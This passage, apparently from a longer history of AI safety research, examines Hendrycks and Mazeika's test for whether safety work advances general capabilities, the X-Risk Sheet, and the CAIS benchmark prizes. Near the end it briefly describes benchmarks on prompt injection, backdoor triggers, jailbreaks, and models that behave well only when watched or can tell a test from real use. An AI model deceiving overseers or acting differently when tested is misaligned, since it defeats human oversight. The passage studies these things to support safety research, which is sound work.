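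Model C's team could truthfully report that anomaly detection had improved by four points, but ordinary progress would have brought the same gain. Models B and D both have an excess of six points, so both meet the weaker standard. Only B meets the stricter one, although D is the best of the four at detecting anomalies. The choice between B and D depends on how harmful the extra five points of accuracy are, which the formula does not measure.

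Model E shows a loophole in the formula. Its team made the classifier less accurate without changing the detection score, yet the excess is positive because a less accurate classifier would usually detect fewer anomalies. Anyone using the formula should therefore also require the safety metric to rise. In practice, developers would have little reason to adopt model E.

A small excess for a new method, such as half a point, might be due to chance, because the ordinary classifiers in the example lie up to one point above or below the line.

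Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". They use the phrase loosely, and a literal ratio would be a bad guide because it depends on how detection is scored. Dividing the detection score by accuracy gives 76/70, or 1.09, for model A and 80/80, or 1.00, for model C, so C has the worse balance by this measure. But a useless detector already scores 50%, so it would be just as reasonable to count only the points above 50. The ratio is then 26/70, or 0.371, for A and 30/80, or 0.375, for C, so C has the better balance.

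A ratio of the two changes has a similar problem. For C it is 4/10, or 0.4, but it becomes 40 if the team writes accuracy as a fraction instead of a percentage. For B the ratio is undefined, because the denominator is zero.

The excess avoids these problems. If accuracy is written as a fraction, the slope becomes 40 and C's change in accuracy becomes 0.1, so the usual gain is still four points. Moving the zero point makes no difference either, because the formula uses only changes.

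The test's result still depends on the choice of scale if the scale is nonlinear. In the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts more than thirty times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. This suits systems in which a single failure would be disastrous, but it may make a method look excellent when its gain in percentage points is ordinary.

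The choice of baseline also matters, because the line describes existing models, whereas the test concerns what would have happened without the safety project. A new way of pretraining could raise the safety scores of every later model, and a safety method that scored above the old line might then only match the new one. ImageNet accuracy is also only one sign of general capability and would probably not reflect an improvement in planning.

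### The paper's replies to objections

One of three objections that Hendrycks and Mazeika answer is that some long-term safety problems appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers must build such models to study them. They reply that many important and neglected problems can be studied now, and that general capabilities are not neglected, so safety researchers can wait for others to advance them. This reply is convincing about how a single researcher should spend the year, but less so for a problem that appears only shortly before a model becomes dangerous, because waiting for others then leaves little time to study it.

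Another objection, from organisations that believe they have the best intentions, is that they must build powerful AI before their competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if someone could, putting the extra resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

The last objection is that safety research gives people a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models too early. The reply was that many companies had no safety research team, so a lack of effort was the more pressing problem. The field should still guard against overconfidence later. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) treats this danger as separate from what it calls the relative progress problem, in which alignment work advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. The distinction is useful because a method can pass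 the capabilities test and still make people overconfident.

The replies do not address enforcement. One reader of the Pragmatic AI Safety programme pointed out that a company that holds back may lose ground to one that does not. This is only partly a problem for the test, because it applies to safety researchers and leaves everyone else free to advance capabilities, but many safety researchers work for companies that want better products.

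### The dispute of January 2023

In a January 2023 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea that capabilities and alignment are separate directions. "They're almost the same thing," he said (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*). He said that progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that progress on safety had also helped capabilities. Commenters below the transcript debated whether safety researchers should avoid capabilities externalities.

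The test counts against training models with human feedback, and its main critic had done early work on that method. He nevertheless disagreed with Altman about the largest risk, an AI that tries to cause harm. He argued that this risk depends on how safe systems are once they reach a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner does not reduce the risk, because weaker systems were never going to kill everyone. He accepted that smarter systems make fewer accidental errors, but thought such errors were only a small part of the danger.

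But he considered it a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities. Researchers would give up realistic approaches, including human feedback and much work on robustness, in return for small delays in the adoption of AI. He proposed weighing the two effects instead:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

Here X is the harm from one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. His example compares a project that brings one unit of safety and no acceleration with another that brings ten units of safety and one of acceleration. The second project is better if X is less than nine, but the stricter standard excludes it regardless of X.

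Researchers can estimate the slope in the excess formula from existing models and use it to work out how much safety ordinary progress would have brought. They cannot estimate X this way, because it depends on how dangerous faster progress is, which no experiment on a classifier can measure. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table above and still disagree about whether model D's team should have published.

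A defender of the test accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. He argued that researchers should still aim for minimal externalities because they are bad at judging that balance case by case. They are uncertain about the effects, under pressure from competitors, and strongly motivated to conclude that their own work is worthwhile. A simple rule makes it harder for them to rationalize, much as a firm limit on drinking can work better than deciding again at each party. This seems the best argument for the stricter standard, and it is strongest inside companies that profit from capabilities.

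His main example was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI's alignment team had trained with human feedback. He believed that this work had led to ChatGPT considerably sooner, and that ChatGPT had then pushed Google to compete harder and drawn billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI.

The critic blamed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, free to everyone at the company's expense. Anthropic had trained a very similar system long before and used it for research with almost no publicity. Altman's interview partly supports the critic. Altman recalls that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months before OpenAI built the chatbot, and that he had expected someone else to build it. This suggests that the interface and the free release account for much of the excitement. The research may also have contributed, since training on human feedback may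 be what made the model pleasant to talk to.

The critic also guessed at the total effect from general considerations. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capabilities, he expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even adding a tenth more people to capabilities research would speed it up by only about 3%, because the researchers would get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. These rough figures are still useful because a defender of the stricter standard would have to explain how a safety project could have an unusually large effect.

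Another commenter argued that safety researchers are unusually likely to imagine advanced AI in detail and to have original ideas about how to design it. He gave the example of human feedback, which others had developed further. The critic replied that original ideas had mattered much less than spending money on larger models. Where people concerned about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had mostly done so by deliberately scaling up models, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and not as a side effect of safety research.

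He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building larger models early to study their dangers. That work deliberately advances capabilities, and researchers could get most of its value by waiting a little, until the larger models exist anyway. A general ban on externalities, by contrast, might stop useful work from ever happening.

The disagreement was partly about what counts as a capability. The critic pointed out that unreliable systems are hard to sell. A method that stops a model from confidently stating falsehoods would remove a major obstacle for a company like Google, so he expected research on honesty to have large side effects. The defender said that he meant general abilities, such as prediction, reasoning and planning, and that making a product more valuable is not the same as making it more intelligent. The defender's definition is easier to measure, but the critic's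 concern remains, because revenue from a more reliable product can pay for a larger model.

The defender relied largely on observed results for his examples of safe areas. He could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research, which studies how models work inside. Training a classifier to resist deliberate attacks usually lowers its accuracy on ImageNet. If such training ever became the best way to raise accuracy, he wrote, capabilities researchers would flood into the area and safety researchers should move to something else. A research area can therefore pass the test one year and fail it a few years later, even if its researchers' aims stay the same.

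## 2022: The first datasets and environments are judged

A researcher can measure a training method's side effect by comparing a model trained with the method to one trained without it, but this is impossible for a benchmark, because publishing one does not change any model by itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet is meant for such cases. In June 2022 they demonstrated it on five earlier papers, one of which had introduced a benchmark. By November, researchers had filled in sheets for at least three more benchmarks.

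### The X-Risk Sheet

The sheet has 15 questions that authors answer about their own paper. The first eight concern the work's long-term effect on AI, such as which hazards it reduces and whether it relies on people being dependable. Questions 9 to 14 apply the capabilities test. Authors answer 9 and 10 in writing and tick a box for each of the other four that applies. The last question is for clarifications.

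| Question | What authors answer | Why Hendrycks and Mazeika included it |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Authors can most simply argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable side effect |
| 10. Red teaming | How might the work hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Authors have to look for weaknesses in their own work |
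| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already study? | A tick suggests a clear side effect |
| 12. General goals | Does it help research towards any of a long list of goals, including prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness? | A tick suggests a clear side effect |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task? | Humans are the one kind of general intelligence that already exists |
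| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them? | A tick suggests a relatively large side effect |

A tick does not mean that a project fails. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive. One of their examples is Outlier Exposure, a 2019 method that trains anomaly detectors on a varied set of real anomalies. They ticked question 13 for it but still concluded that it improves the balance between safety and capabilities.

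That was the only tick in the 20 boxes for questions 11 to 14 across the five examples. Hendrycks and Mazeika chose papers they thought reduced risk, and had co-written two of them. The examples show readers how to defend a good project but don't include one that failed.

### Jiminy Cricket

Jiminy Cricket is a suite of 25 text adventure games from 2021. An agent reads a description of its surroundings and types its next action. The makers went through each game's source code and labelled actions as good or bad, with killing as bad and acts of kindness as good. Researchers can see how an agent behaves across many situations, as well as how well it plays. The makers also tested an "artificial conscience", which uses a model of human values to steer an agent away from immoral actions.

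Hendrycks and Mazeika, who helped make the suite, defended it by arguing that it was not very new. The games overlap with Jericho, an existing collection of text games for developing and testing agents. Anyone who wanted to train a more capable agent could already use Jericho, so the paper added few environments for that purpose. It mainly added a "safety dimension" to existing research.

They admitted one side effect. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, they had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster, which is useful to everyone. They called this a minor part of the work and noted that other tools already gave similar speedups, so they left question 12 blank, along with 11, 13 and 14.

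A stricter reader would probably have ticked the boxes for questions 11 and 12. Question 11 covers established capabilities tasks, and playing such games is one if researchers were already using them to develop capable agents. Question 12 lists sequential decision making, which a text adventure requires, and the stated reason for leaving that box blank covers only the faster code. Leaving both boxes blank makes sense if "this work" means only the moral labels, but the labels and the games were released as one suite.

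The tick under question 6, in the first half of the sheet, also bears on the balance. Authors tick this question if it is implausible that any system could ever do the task much better than people. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked it for Jiminy Cricket because people wrote all the moral labels and can already avoid the harmful actions. They had included the question to identify problems that a future human-level AI might make obsolete, so the tick is a hint that generally capable agents might behave well in these games without help from safety researchers. They replied that researchers could still improve safety in the games faster than capabilities. That seems right, since an agent may recognise a harmful action and take it anyway if the game rewards it.

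### From measuring to arguing

Another of the five sheets covers adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on inputs designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika could say there that the method lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training require considerably more computation, which anyone with the code can check. For Jiminy Cricket they could say only that similar games already existed. They could not have measured the side effect by experiment in June 2022, because it depended on what other people would do with the games over the following years.

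Someone could collect part of the evidence later by finding every team that trained an agent on the games and testing whether those agents also improved at other tasks. But this would leave out the baseline, which is what those teams would have done without Jiminy Cricket. Some would have trained agents on Jericho, and others would have done something unrelated.

Under question 1, Hendrycks and Mazeika praised the games as diverse and rich in meaning, unlike earlier environments for safety research. These qualities make a safety test more convincing, but they also make an environment more useful for training. Oddly, if the makers had written 25 equally rich games from scratch, they would have had a better claim to have built something new for safety but a worse answer to question 9, because they could no longer argue from overlap.

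In the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika also counted other people's work more readily as a benefit than as a cost. Under question 3, which concerns indirect benefits, they credited Jiminy Cricket with making a safety problem concrete and making repeated progress on it easier. Those benefits depend entirely on researchers using the benchmark later. In the section on capabilities, they considered how much new material the suite supplied but did not discuss whether it might draw more people to text games. Some of those people would have reason to work on capabilities, because an agent that never leaves the first room faces few moral choices, so a team that wants interesting results may build a better player first.

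### Verdicts on other kinds of data

The fifth post in Pragmatic AI Safety judges a broader range of work, covering 12 areas of safety research. For each area, Hendrycks and his co-author assessed how much general progress would help with the problem and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities. These correspond to the two questions the test raises for a benchmark.

Hendrycks and a co-author mostly judged research areas, and a verdict on an area does not always apply to a dataset. In the table, "explicit" means that they stated the verdict about that kind of data or score. "Implied" means that the verdict follows from what they wrote about the research area. "Inferred" means that the verdict comes from applying their reasons to something they did not judge.

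| Kind of data or score | Side effect on general capabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test whether a model's answers are true | Large, as far as they reward accuracy | Implied |
| Tests of honesty | Small | Implied |
| Scores that mix calibration with accuracy | Safety researchers should avoid them as the main measure | Explicit |
| Moral judgements about everyday situations | Small | Implied |
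| People's preferences between a model's answers | Large | Explicit |
| Examples that people write to fool language models | Seems to raise general capabilities | Explicit |
| Questions about future events | Unclear | Explicit |
| University-level exam questions, as in MMLU | Probably large | Inferred |

The entry on examples written to fool language models is surprising because resistance to attack was one of the safest areas on the list. Automatically generated attacks on text do little for general capabilities, but training on examples that people write by hand seems to make language models better overall. Hendrycks and his co-author did not explain why. A likely reason is that a person trying to fool a language model looks for gaps in its understanding, so training on the resulting examples teaches it something useful. Two datasets with the same safety purpose can therefore have different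 side effects depending on who wrote the examples.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Hendrycks and Mazeika had divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and counted only accuracy as plainly a general capability. They were advising researchers on what to work on, but their division can also be used to judge a test such as TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Neither text from 2022 contains a verdict on TruthfulQA. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's reasoning, it would be a mixed case, because a model can score higher by knowing more facts or by no longer repeating the misconceptions.

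Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that they chose honesty as a goal because it is narrower than truthfulness. They saw little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and thought lying might even become a better strategy for a model that is good at it. But they acknowledged that a tool for detecting lies might uncover knowledge that a model has but does not normally use, and that someone could then use the tool to improve the model's performance.

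Their advice on calibration concerns the scoring rule, which matters as much as the questions do. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. One common score for stated confidence is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here are three invented models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer:

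| Model | Stated confidence | Answers right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0.10 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. Model C is badly calibrated, yet its Brier score is also much better than A's. A team could therefore climb a leaderboard ranked by Brier score by making its model more accurate without improving its calibration, or even while worsening it. For this reason, Hendrycks and his co-author recommended scores that measure only the gap between confidence and accuracy. They added that most machine-learning researchers already used such scores.

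A model that guesses on true-or-false questions and always states 50% confidence has almost no calibration error, although it is useless. A benchmark that rewards only calibration must either give that model a good score or report accuracy separately. Reporting both calibration and accuracy is better, and it fits the 2022 test.

### Moral judgements and human preferences

ETHICS, published in 2020 by Hendrycks and six co-authors, is a dataset of short written situations with people's moral judgements of them. In one part, a model learns to score how pleasant a situation would be for the person in it. Hendrycks and his co-author on the post did not judge ETHICS separately, but they approved of the kind of research it supports. They thought researchers who modelled lasting values, such as wellbeing and impartiality, could easily avoid side effects. They also expected these values to remain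 relevant if the world changed drastically, whereas a preference for one book summary over another might not.

The artificial conscience in Jiminy Cricket builds on ETHICS, so at least one later project used the dataset for safety. Judging a benchmark requires this kind of evidence, but one case cannot rule out other uses, and the same group made both ETHICS and Jiminy Cricket.

The post gives less reason to think that ETHICS measures safety. Hendrycks and his co-author accepted that a model with a better understanding of the world will also better understand how morality fits into it. Scores on a moral dataset may therefore rise with every new model, even if work on the dataset does not improve general capabilities. Ren and colleagues later measured how closely such scores correlate with capabilities.

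*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) extended this line of work from text to video, and came with an X-Risk Sheet. It introduced two datasets of clips from Reddit and Instagram. For one, paid annotators chose which of 27 emotions, such as awe, boredom and empathic pain, each clip made them feel, and rated how strongly they felt each one. For the other, they judged which of two clips was more pleasant. The researchers hoped that AI systems that could predict these responses would pursue better goals than watch time or clicks.

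In the sheet, they conceded that predicting emotions from video might be hard enough to lead to better video understanding in general. They considered this highly unlikely, because a team could also improve its score by collecting more emotional responses or by building psychological theory into its model. They also argued that most people are good at reading emotions, so the skill does not depend much on intelligence or education.

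The experiments give some reason for doubt. They mainly took general video models that had already learned to recognise human actions and trained them to predict emotions. A team could try to raise its score by using a better general video model, as teams do on ordinary video benchmarks. Specialised methods might still do better, but the benchmark's rules don't favour them.

The sheet contains another argument that applies only to benchmarks. The researchers wrote that even if specialised work on the task proved difficult, it would be valuable to track how far general progress in video understanding improves predictions of emotion. This is a good reason to publish a safety benchmark whose scores turn out to follow capabilities, because someone has to discover that they do, but it is a weaker reason to keep treating a rising score as progress in safety once people know.

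The sheet also discussed misuse. A model that predicts what people will feel could help make propaganda or addictive videos more effective. The capabilities test would not detect this danger, because a narrow skill can be harmful without making a model more capable in general.

The post is much harsher on learning people's preferences about tasks, calling the side effects "obvious" because people prefer smarter models. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) nevertheless built a benchmark for this kind of learning in *The Expertise Problem* and filled in a sheet for it. They worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and did not help write the 2022 paper.

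Most methods for training from human feedback treat everyone who gives feedback as equally reliable, although an expert on one part of a task may know little about another. To study this, Daniels-Koch and Freedman extended an existing benchmark with four simulated teachers, each reliable about different situations. They tested a leading method on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and walking. On the walking task, the average reward was 259 with randomly chosen teachers and 890 when feedback always came from the teacher who knew most about the situation. With real people, nobody would know in advance which teacher that was, so the result shows how much a future method might gain by identifying the right one.

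Their answers to the questions about capabilities were unusually frank. They wrote that learning from human feedback had already remarkably improved language models, and that further progress might hasten existential risk and let more people misuse advanced systems by reducing the expertise needed to train them. Under question 12, they accepted that their work could help make agents more helpful and better at research and sequential decisions.

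Their main defence was that some tasks are harder to specify than others. A company can easily measure clicks or profit and train a system to increase them, but good alignment research is much harder to define. Better learning from feedback might keep AI from falling behind on tasks that are hard to specify, though they called this outcome uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument. They applied the idea of differential development to two kinds of capability, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika apply it to safety and capability. Their defence fails if better feedback speeds up progress on both kinds of task equally, and language models trained on feedback did improve at many ordinary tasks.

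Under question 11, Daniels-Koch and Freedman argued that they had mainly described a problem, not proposed a general solution. The makers of almost any benchmark could excuse their work the same way. Daniels-Koch and Freedman made a more useful point in closing, that the details of the expertise problem were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views about learning from feedback. A benchmark that serves one family of methods will usually be about as good or bad for safety as those methods, which a reader can assess directly.

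### Forecasting and Autocast

Hendrycks and Mazeika were least sure of themselves on forecasting. In the same month that their paper appeared, they and other colleagues of Zou and Xiao (2022) introduced a benchmark called Autocast in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. Autocast contains 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, such as how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021. It includes more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model could be given only information available at the time. The best model answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human competitors and 50% for guessing.

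In the sheet, Zou and colleagues called the relation between forecasting and general capabilities unclear. They ticked question 12 because the benchmark supports research on prediction, and therefore on planning. Under question 10, they quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that "prediction is the essence of intelligence." They also committed to advising safety researchers to drop forecasting if even plain engineering work on it turned out to have side effects that were hard to avoid.

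One of their two reasons for hope was that intelligence predicts people's forecasting skill only moderately, and hardly at all at the extremes, so they left question 13 blank. This is weak evidence about AI. Among people who are all very intelligent, differences in intelligence are too small to explain much about almost any skill. Language models also acquire skills differently from people, and abilities that are separate in humans may improve together in a model.

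Their other reason was that teams could build better systems around a model without improving the model itself. The paper's results allow a rough check of this. Zou and colleagues tested a language model in three sizes, with and without ten relevant news articles for each question. The scores below combine all question types. The human forecasters scored 82.5.

| | 0.2 billion parameters | 0.8 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
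|---|---|---|---|
| Without news articles | 32.4 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| With news articles | 33.5 | 37.4 | 40.6 |

Making the model 14 times larger did not by itself raise its Autocast score. Giving the largest model news articles raised its score by about eight points, so engineering did help, as the researchers had hoped. But the articles added only about one point for the smallest model. The more capable model made better use of the same news, so a team could raise its score by improving either the model or the system around it. Finding and using relevant documents is also a skill that helps with many tasks besides forecasting.

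The choice of scores was also mixed. Zou and colleagues scored true-or-false and multiple-choice questions by accuracy, the share of correct answers. They measured calibration on a companion set of numerical questions, where a model gives a range and states how confident it is that the answer lies inside. By the reasoning that Hendrycks applied to truthfulness, the companion set is a safer choice than the main accuracy score. But political leaders want forecasts that are both accurate and well calibrated, so a forecasting benchmark cannot simply leave out accuracy.

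Later in 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter announced a competition with $625,000 in prizes for improving on Autocast. The prize money gave teams a strong reason to raise the score by any method that worked, which makes the condition about stopping look weak. Zou and colleagues had also not said how large a side effect would be too large, or who would check for one.

### No verdict on MMLU

In 2020, Hendrycks, Mazeika and five co-authors published MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects. One subject is law, and the 2021 agenda cites MMLU in support of teaching models the law. Developers came to use MMLU as a standard measure of what language models know, so it would have been an obvious case for the test. The people who wrote the test had also helped build MMLU.

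Neither the 2022 paper nor the fifth post in Pragmatic AI Safety contains a verdict on MMLU. A likelier explanation than MMLU's age is that Hendrycks and Mazeika were judging work that people presented as safety research, and MMLU is a capability benchmark. MMLU is older than the test, but so are Jiminy Cricket and the other four papers that they used as examples.

If its makers had filled in a sheet, they would have had trouble leaving the boxes blank. Answering questions was an established capabilities task, and knowledge and reasoning are close to the centre of the list in question 12. Education also strongly predicts how well people do on university exams, which is relevant to question 13. The makers could have replied that people need to know what models can do to prepare for the dangers. The sheet has no question about this benefit, although authors could describe it under question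 3, whose examples of indirect benefits include better monitoring.

### Prizes for risk analyses, and doubts about the sheet

In 2022, authors had a financial reason to write about existential risk. A machine-learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, offered $50,000 for its best papers. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the workshop offered another $50,000 for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The deadline was September 30th.

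One critic compared the sheets with the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before an experiment. He recalled that most students did what they had already planned and then adjusted their answers just before the deadline. His example was the Autocast sheet. He had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and writing questions about AI, and stopped because he decided the work did not matter much for alignment. He thought the sheet allowed such abstract arguments that almost any AI paper could claim to reduce existential risk. If sheets became common, he expected researchers would have to talk about safety when they had nothing to say.

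A defender, who worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they already exploited conversations and vague blog posts more. Without the sheet, the Autocast researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and critics would have had no written claim to attack. He wanted sheets only from authors who sought safety funding or called their work safety research and wanted reviewers to challenge the answers.

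The benchmark sheets support the defender on this point. Daniels-Koch and Freedman set out the case against their own project, and Zou and colleagues named a condition under which people should abandon theirs. Readers can hold them to both statements. But the sheet doesn't require anyone to revisit the answers after other researchers have used the benchmark and its side effects have had time to appear.

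The three new benchmark sheets date from June, October and November 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika contributed to the first two, so only the third is evidence that the practice had spread beyond its inventors. It is less clear how long the practice continued. The sheet was voluntary, and the $50,000 for risk analyses was tied to a single workshop.

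## 2022 to 2025: Prize competitions set rules for new safety benchmarks

Researchers usually fill in an X-Risk Sheet after they have built the benchmark, but funders can apply the capabilities test earlier, when they decide which benchmarks to pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Hendrycks works, announced prize competitions for safety benchmarks in 2022 and 2024 and named him as a judge of both.

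### The cancelled competition of 2022

The Center for AI Safety announced its *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* in October 2022, promising at least $100,000 in prizes and up to $500,000 if the entries were good enough. A good idea would earn $50,000 and an outstanding one $100,000. Entrants needed only a short write-up that made the case for the benchmark and explained how to build it, not a dataset or code. For especially promising proposals, the organisers might also pay for data collection and engineering, according to the ML Safety Newsletter.

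The competition's four categories were alignment, monitoring, robustness and safety applications. They closely followed the 2021 agenda, which had called the last one external safety. A draft list of 20 topics, apparently written for the competition, contained more specific ideas. For example, researchers could measure power-seeking with a video game in which hoarding weapons helps an agent win, and see whether the agent still hoards them after people tell it not to. They could also build a series of sabotaged models, each harder to recognise than the last, and find out when detection methods stop working.

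The organisers' main criterion was that a benchmark should motivate or advance research that reduces existential risks from AI. Neither their announcement nor the newsletter's call for entries mentions general capabilities. This is odd, because Hendrycks had published the test only four months earlier. The same issue of the newsletter even warns that work on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, might advance capabilities. The announcement directs entrants to the fifth post in Pragmatic AI Safety for research directions, and that post includes verdicts on side effects, but entrants were not told that a side effect could lose them a prize.

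Like the 2022 paper, the draft list favours tests of honesty over tests of truthfulness and avoids people's preferences about tasks. According to the list, a good cyberdefence benchmark would encourage only defensive skills and be of little use to attackers. The entry on tests for newly emerging capabilities contains an unanswered note about information hazards and, it seems, capabilities externalities. Its writer had noticed that a test of dangerous skills might itself be a problem.

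The prize money came from a regranting programme of the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt about two weeks after the announcement. A reader asked below the Center for AI Safety's post whether this ended the competition, and someone replied that it had not been cancelled. The competition's website later stopped working, and Oliver Z, who recruited staff for the Center on the same forum, then confirmed that the competition had lost its funding "due to the FTX Collapse". So nobody knows how the judges would have treated a promising idea with a large side effect.

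One supporter had hoped that the prizes would get people to switch from research close to capabilities to research on safety. If that happened often, it would be an argument for funding even a safety benchmark that somewhat advances capabilities, because a person who switches to it from building stronger models may speed up AI less than before. The X-Risk Sheet has no question about what a benchmark's users worked on previously.

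### SafeBench's rules

The Center tried again in March 2024 with SafeBench, funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. SafeBench offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Entrants now had to submit a worked-out benchmark with its source code, and they could not enter one they had released before the competition opened.

This time the organisers included a rule about capabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* states that "benchmarks must clearly delineate safety and capabilities". The aim, as with the 2022 test, was to encourage progress in safety without encouraging general advances in capabilities.

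"Delineate" can be read in two ways, however. The strict reading requires a benchmark's score to separate safety from general ability, so that a more capable model does not automatically score better. The loose reading only requires the makers to be clear about which of the two they are measuring. A test of pure hacking skill meets only the loose requirement.

*Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an independent listing of competitions, gives six criteria for SafeBench entries:

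- the benchmark clearly assesses the safety of AI systems
- progress on it would be beneficial
- it is fine-grained
- the results are easy to evaluate
- the difficulty is appropriate
- the entry includes code.

Side effects on capabilities are not on this list, though a judge could consider them under the second criterion.

The organisers required entrants to publish their code and data on GitHub by default. If a benchmark dealt with a dangerous capability, the organisers would decide case by case whether to release the data. Withholding it would keep the tasks away from criminals and from developers looking for training material. The Center for AI Safety reported that the code and datasets of all eight winners were public, including those that test hacking and laboratory skills.

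### Would it be good if scores rose?

Judges who ask whether progress on a benchmark would be beneficial may reach a different verdict from judges who ask whether it would also raise general capabilities. Here are two invented benchmarks, with invented results for a team that trains a model to do well on each:

| | Logbook | Keypad |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the fault in ten years of a dam's maintenance records that later caused a leak | Give the factory default code for each of 5,000 burglar alarms |
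| Benchmark score before and after training | 40% → 65% | 10% → 60% |
| General exam score before and after training | 70% → 76% | 70% → 70% |
| Does the work also raise general capabilities? | Yes | No |
| Would it be good if scores rose? | Yes, because fewer dams would fail | No, because burglars could get the codes |

Doing well on Logbook requires a model to read very long documents and work out what caused what, skills that help with many other tasks. Keypad only requires memorising a lot of manuals. If somebody presented both as safety benchmarks, Logbook would fail the strict version of the 2022 test and Keypad would pass.

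The test fails on Keypad because Hendrycks and Mazeika start with a safety metric and assume that a higher score is safer. That assumption is reasonable for anomaly detection, but someone has to check it for each new benchmark, and SafeBench's criterion about beneficial progress requires the judges to do so. On Logbook, the criterion can fail instead, because a judge may think of the dams and overlook the general reasoning.

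A more careful judge would count every effect of a rising score, including faster progress in AI. The single criterion would then cover both concerns, but it would be much harder to apply. The judge would have to decide how many safer dams make up for a slightly more capable model. That depends on how harmful faster progress is, which the two sides disagreed about in January 2023.

Even Keypad could be useful if nobody tried to raise its score. An AI company could run it privately before releasing a model, find that the model knows the codes, and stop it from giving them out. Neither of the two questions covers this benefit, which would come from knowing the score.

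### The eight winners

The competition received nearly 100 entries, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025). Half of the winning benchmarks test whether people can get past an AI system's safeguards through attack, sabotage or deception, or can catch a system that is misbehaving. The other half test dangerous or potentially dangerous skills.

| Winner | Prize | What a better result means |
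|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | An agent that is harder to hijack with instructions hidden in the data it reads |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | A model that is harder to sabotage with hidden triggers |
| Cybench | $50,000 | A more skilled hacker |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | A model that is harder to trick into breaking its rules |
| Poser | $20,000 | A better method for catching models that fake good behaviour |
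| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | A more skilled hacker |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | A model that knows more about itself and its circumstances |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | A more skilled laboratory assistant |

The last three benchmarks in the table and Cybench together received $110,000, or 44% of the money.

Poser fits the 2022 test best. It consists of 324 pairs of language models. In each pair, one model consistently behaves well and the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to get caught. Researchers have to tell them apart using only the models' internal workings. The score measures the detection method and the models stay the same, so a team cannot improve its result by making a model more capable. The anomaly detectors that Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted in 2022 had much the same advantage.

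AgentDojo is a less clear case. It has 629 security tests, but also 97 realistic tasks for an agent to complete, and the Center noted that even the basic tasks were hard for the agents of the time. A team could use the tasks to build a more capable assistant and largely ignore the attacks.

The Situational Awareness Dataset has more than 13,000 questions, some of which test whether a model can tell an internal evaluation from real use. A model that is good at this could behave well only when it is being tested, so safety researchers have reason to measure the skill but not to increase it. Training a model on the questions would be a bad idea even if it didn't affect general capabilities. Better performance on BioLP-bench, in which models find and correct mistakes in biological lab protocols, could do both good and harm, because the same skill helps honest biologists and people trying to make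 a weapon.

Explaining the three first prizes, the Center said the judges had emphasised usefulness for testing the most advanced models, relevance to current safety problems, and large datasets with broad coverage. It did not mention side effects. Four winners measure skills directly, so the judges cannot have strictly applied the rule about distinguishing safety from capabilities.

### How Cybench works

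*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the most prominent of these skill tests, consists of 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Submitting the right flag solves the task, so a computer can grade it.

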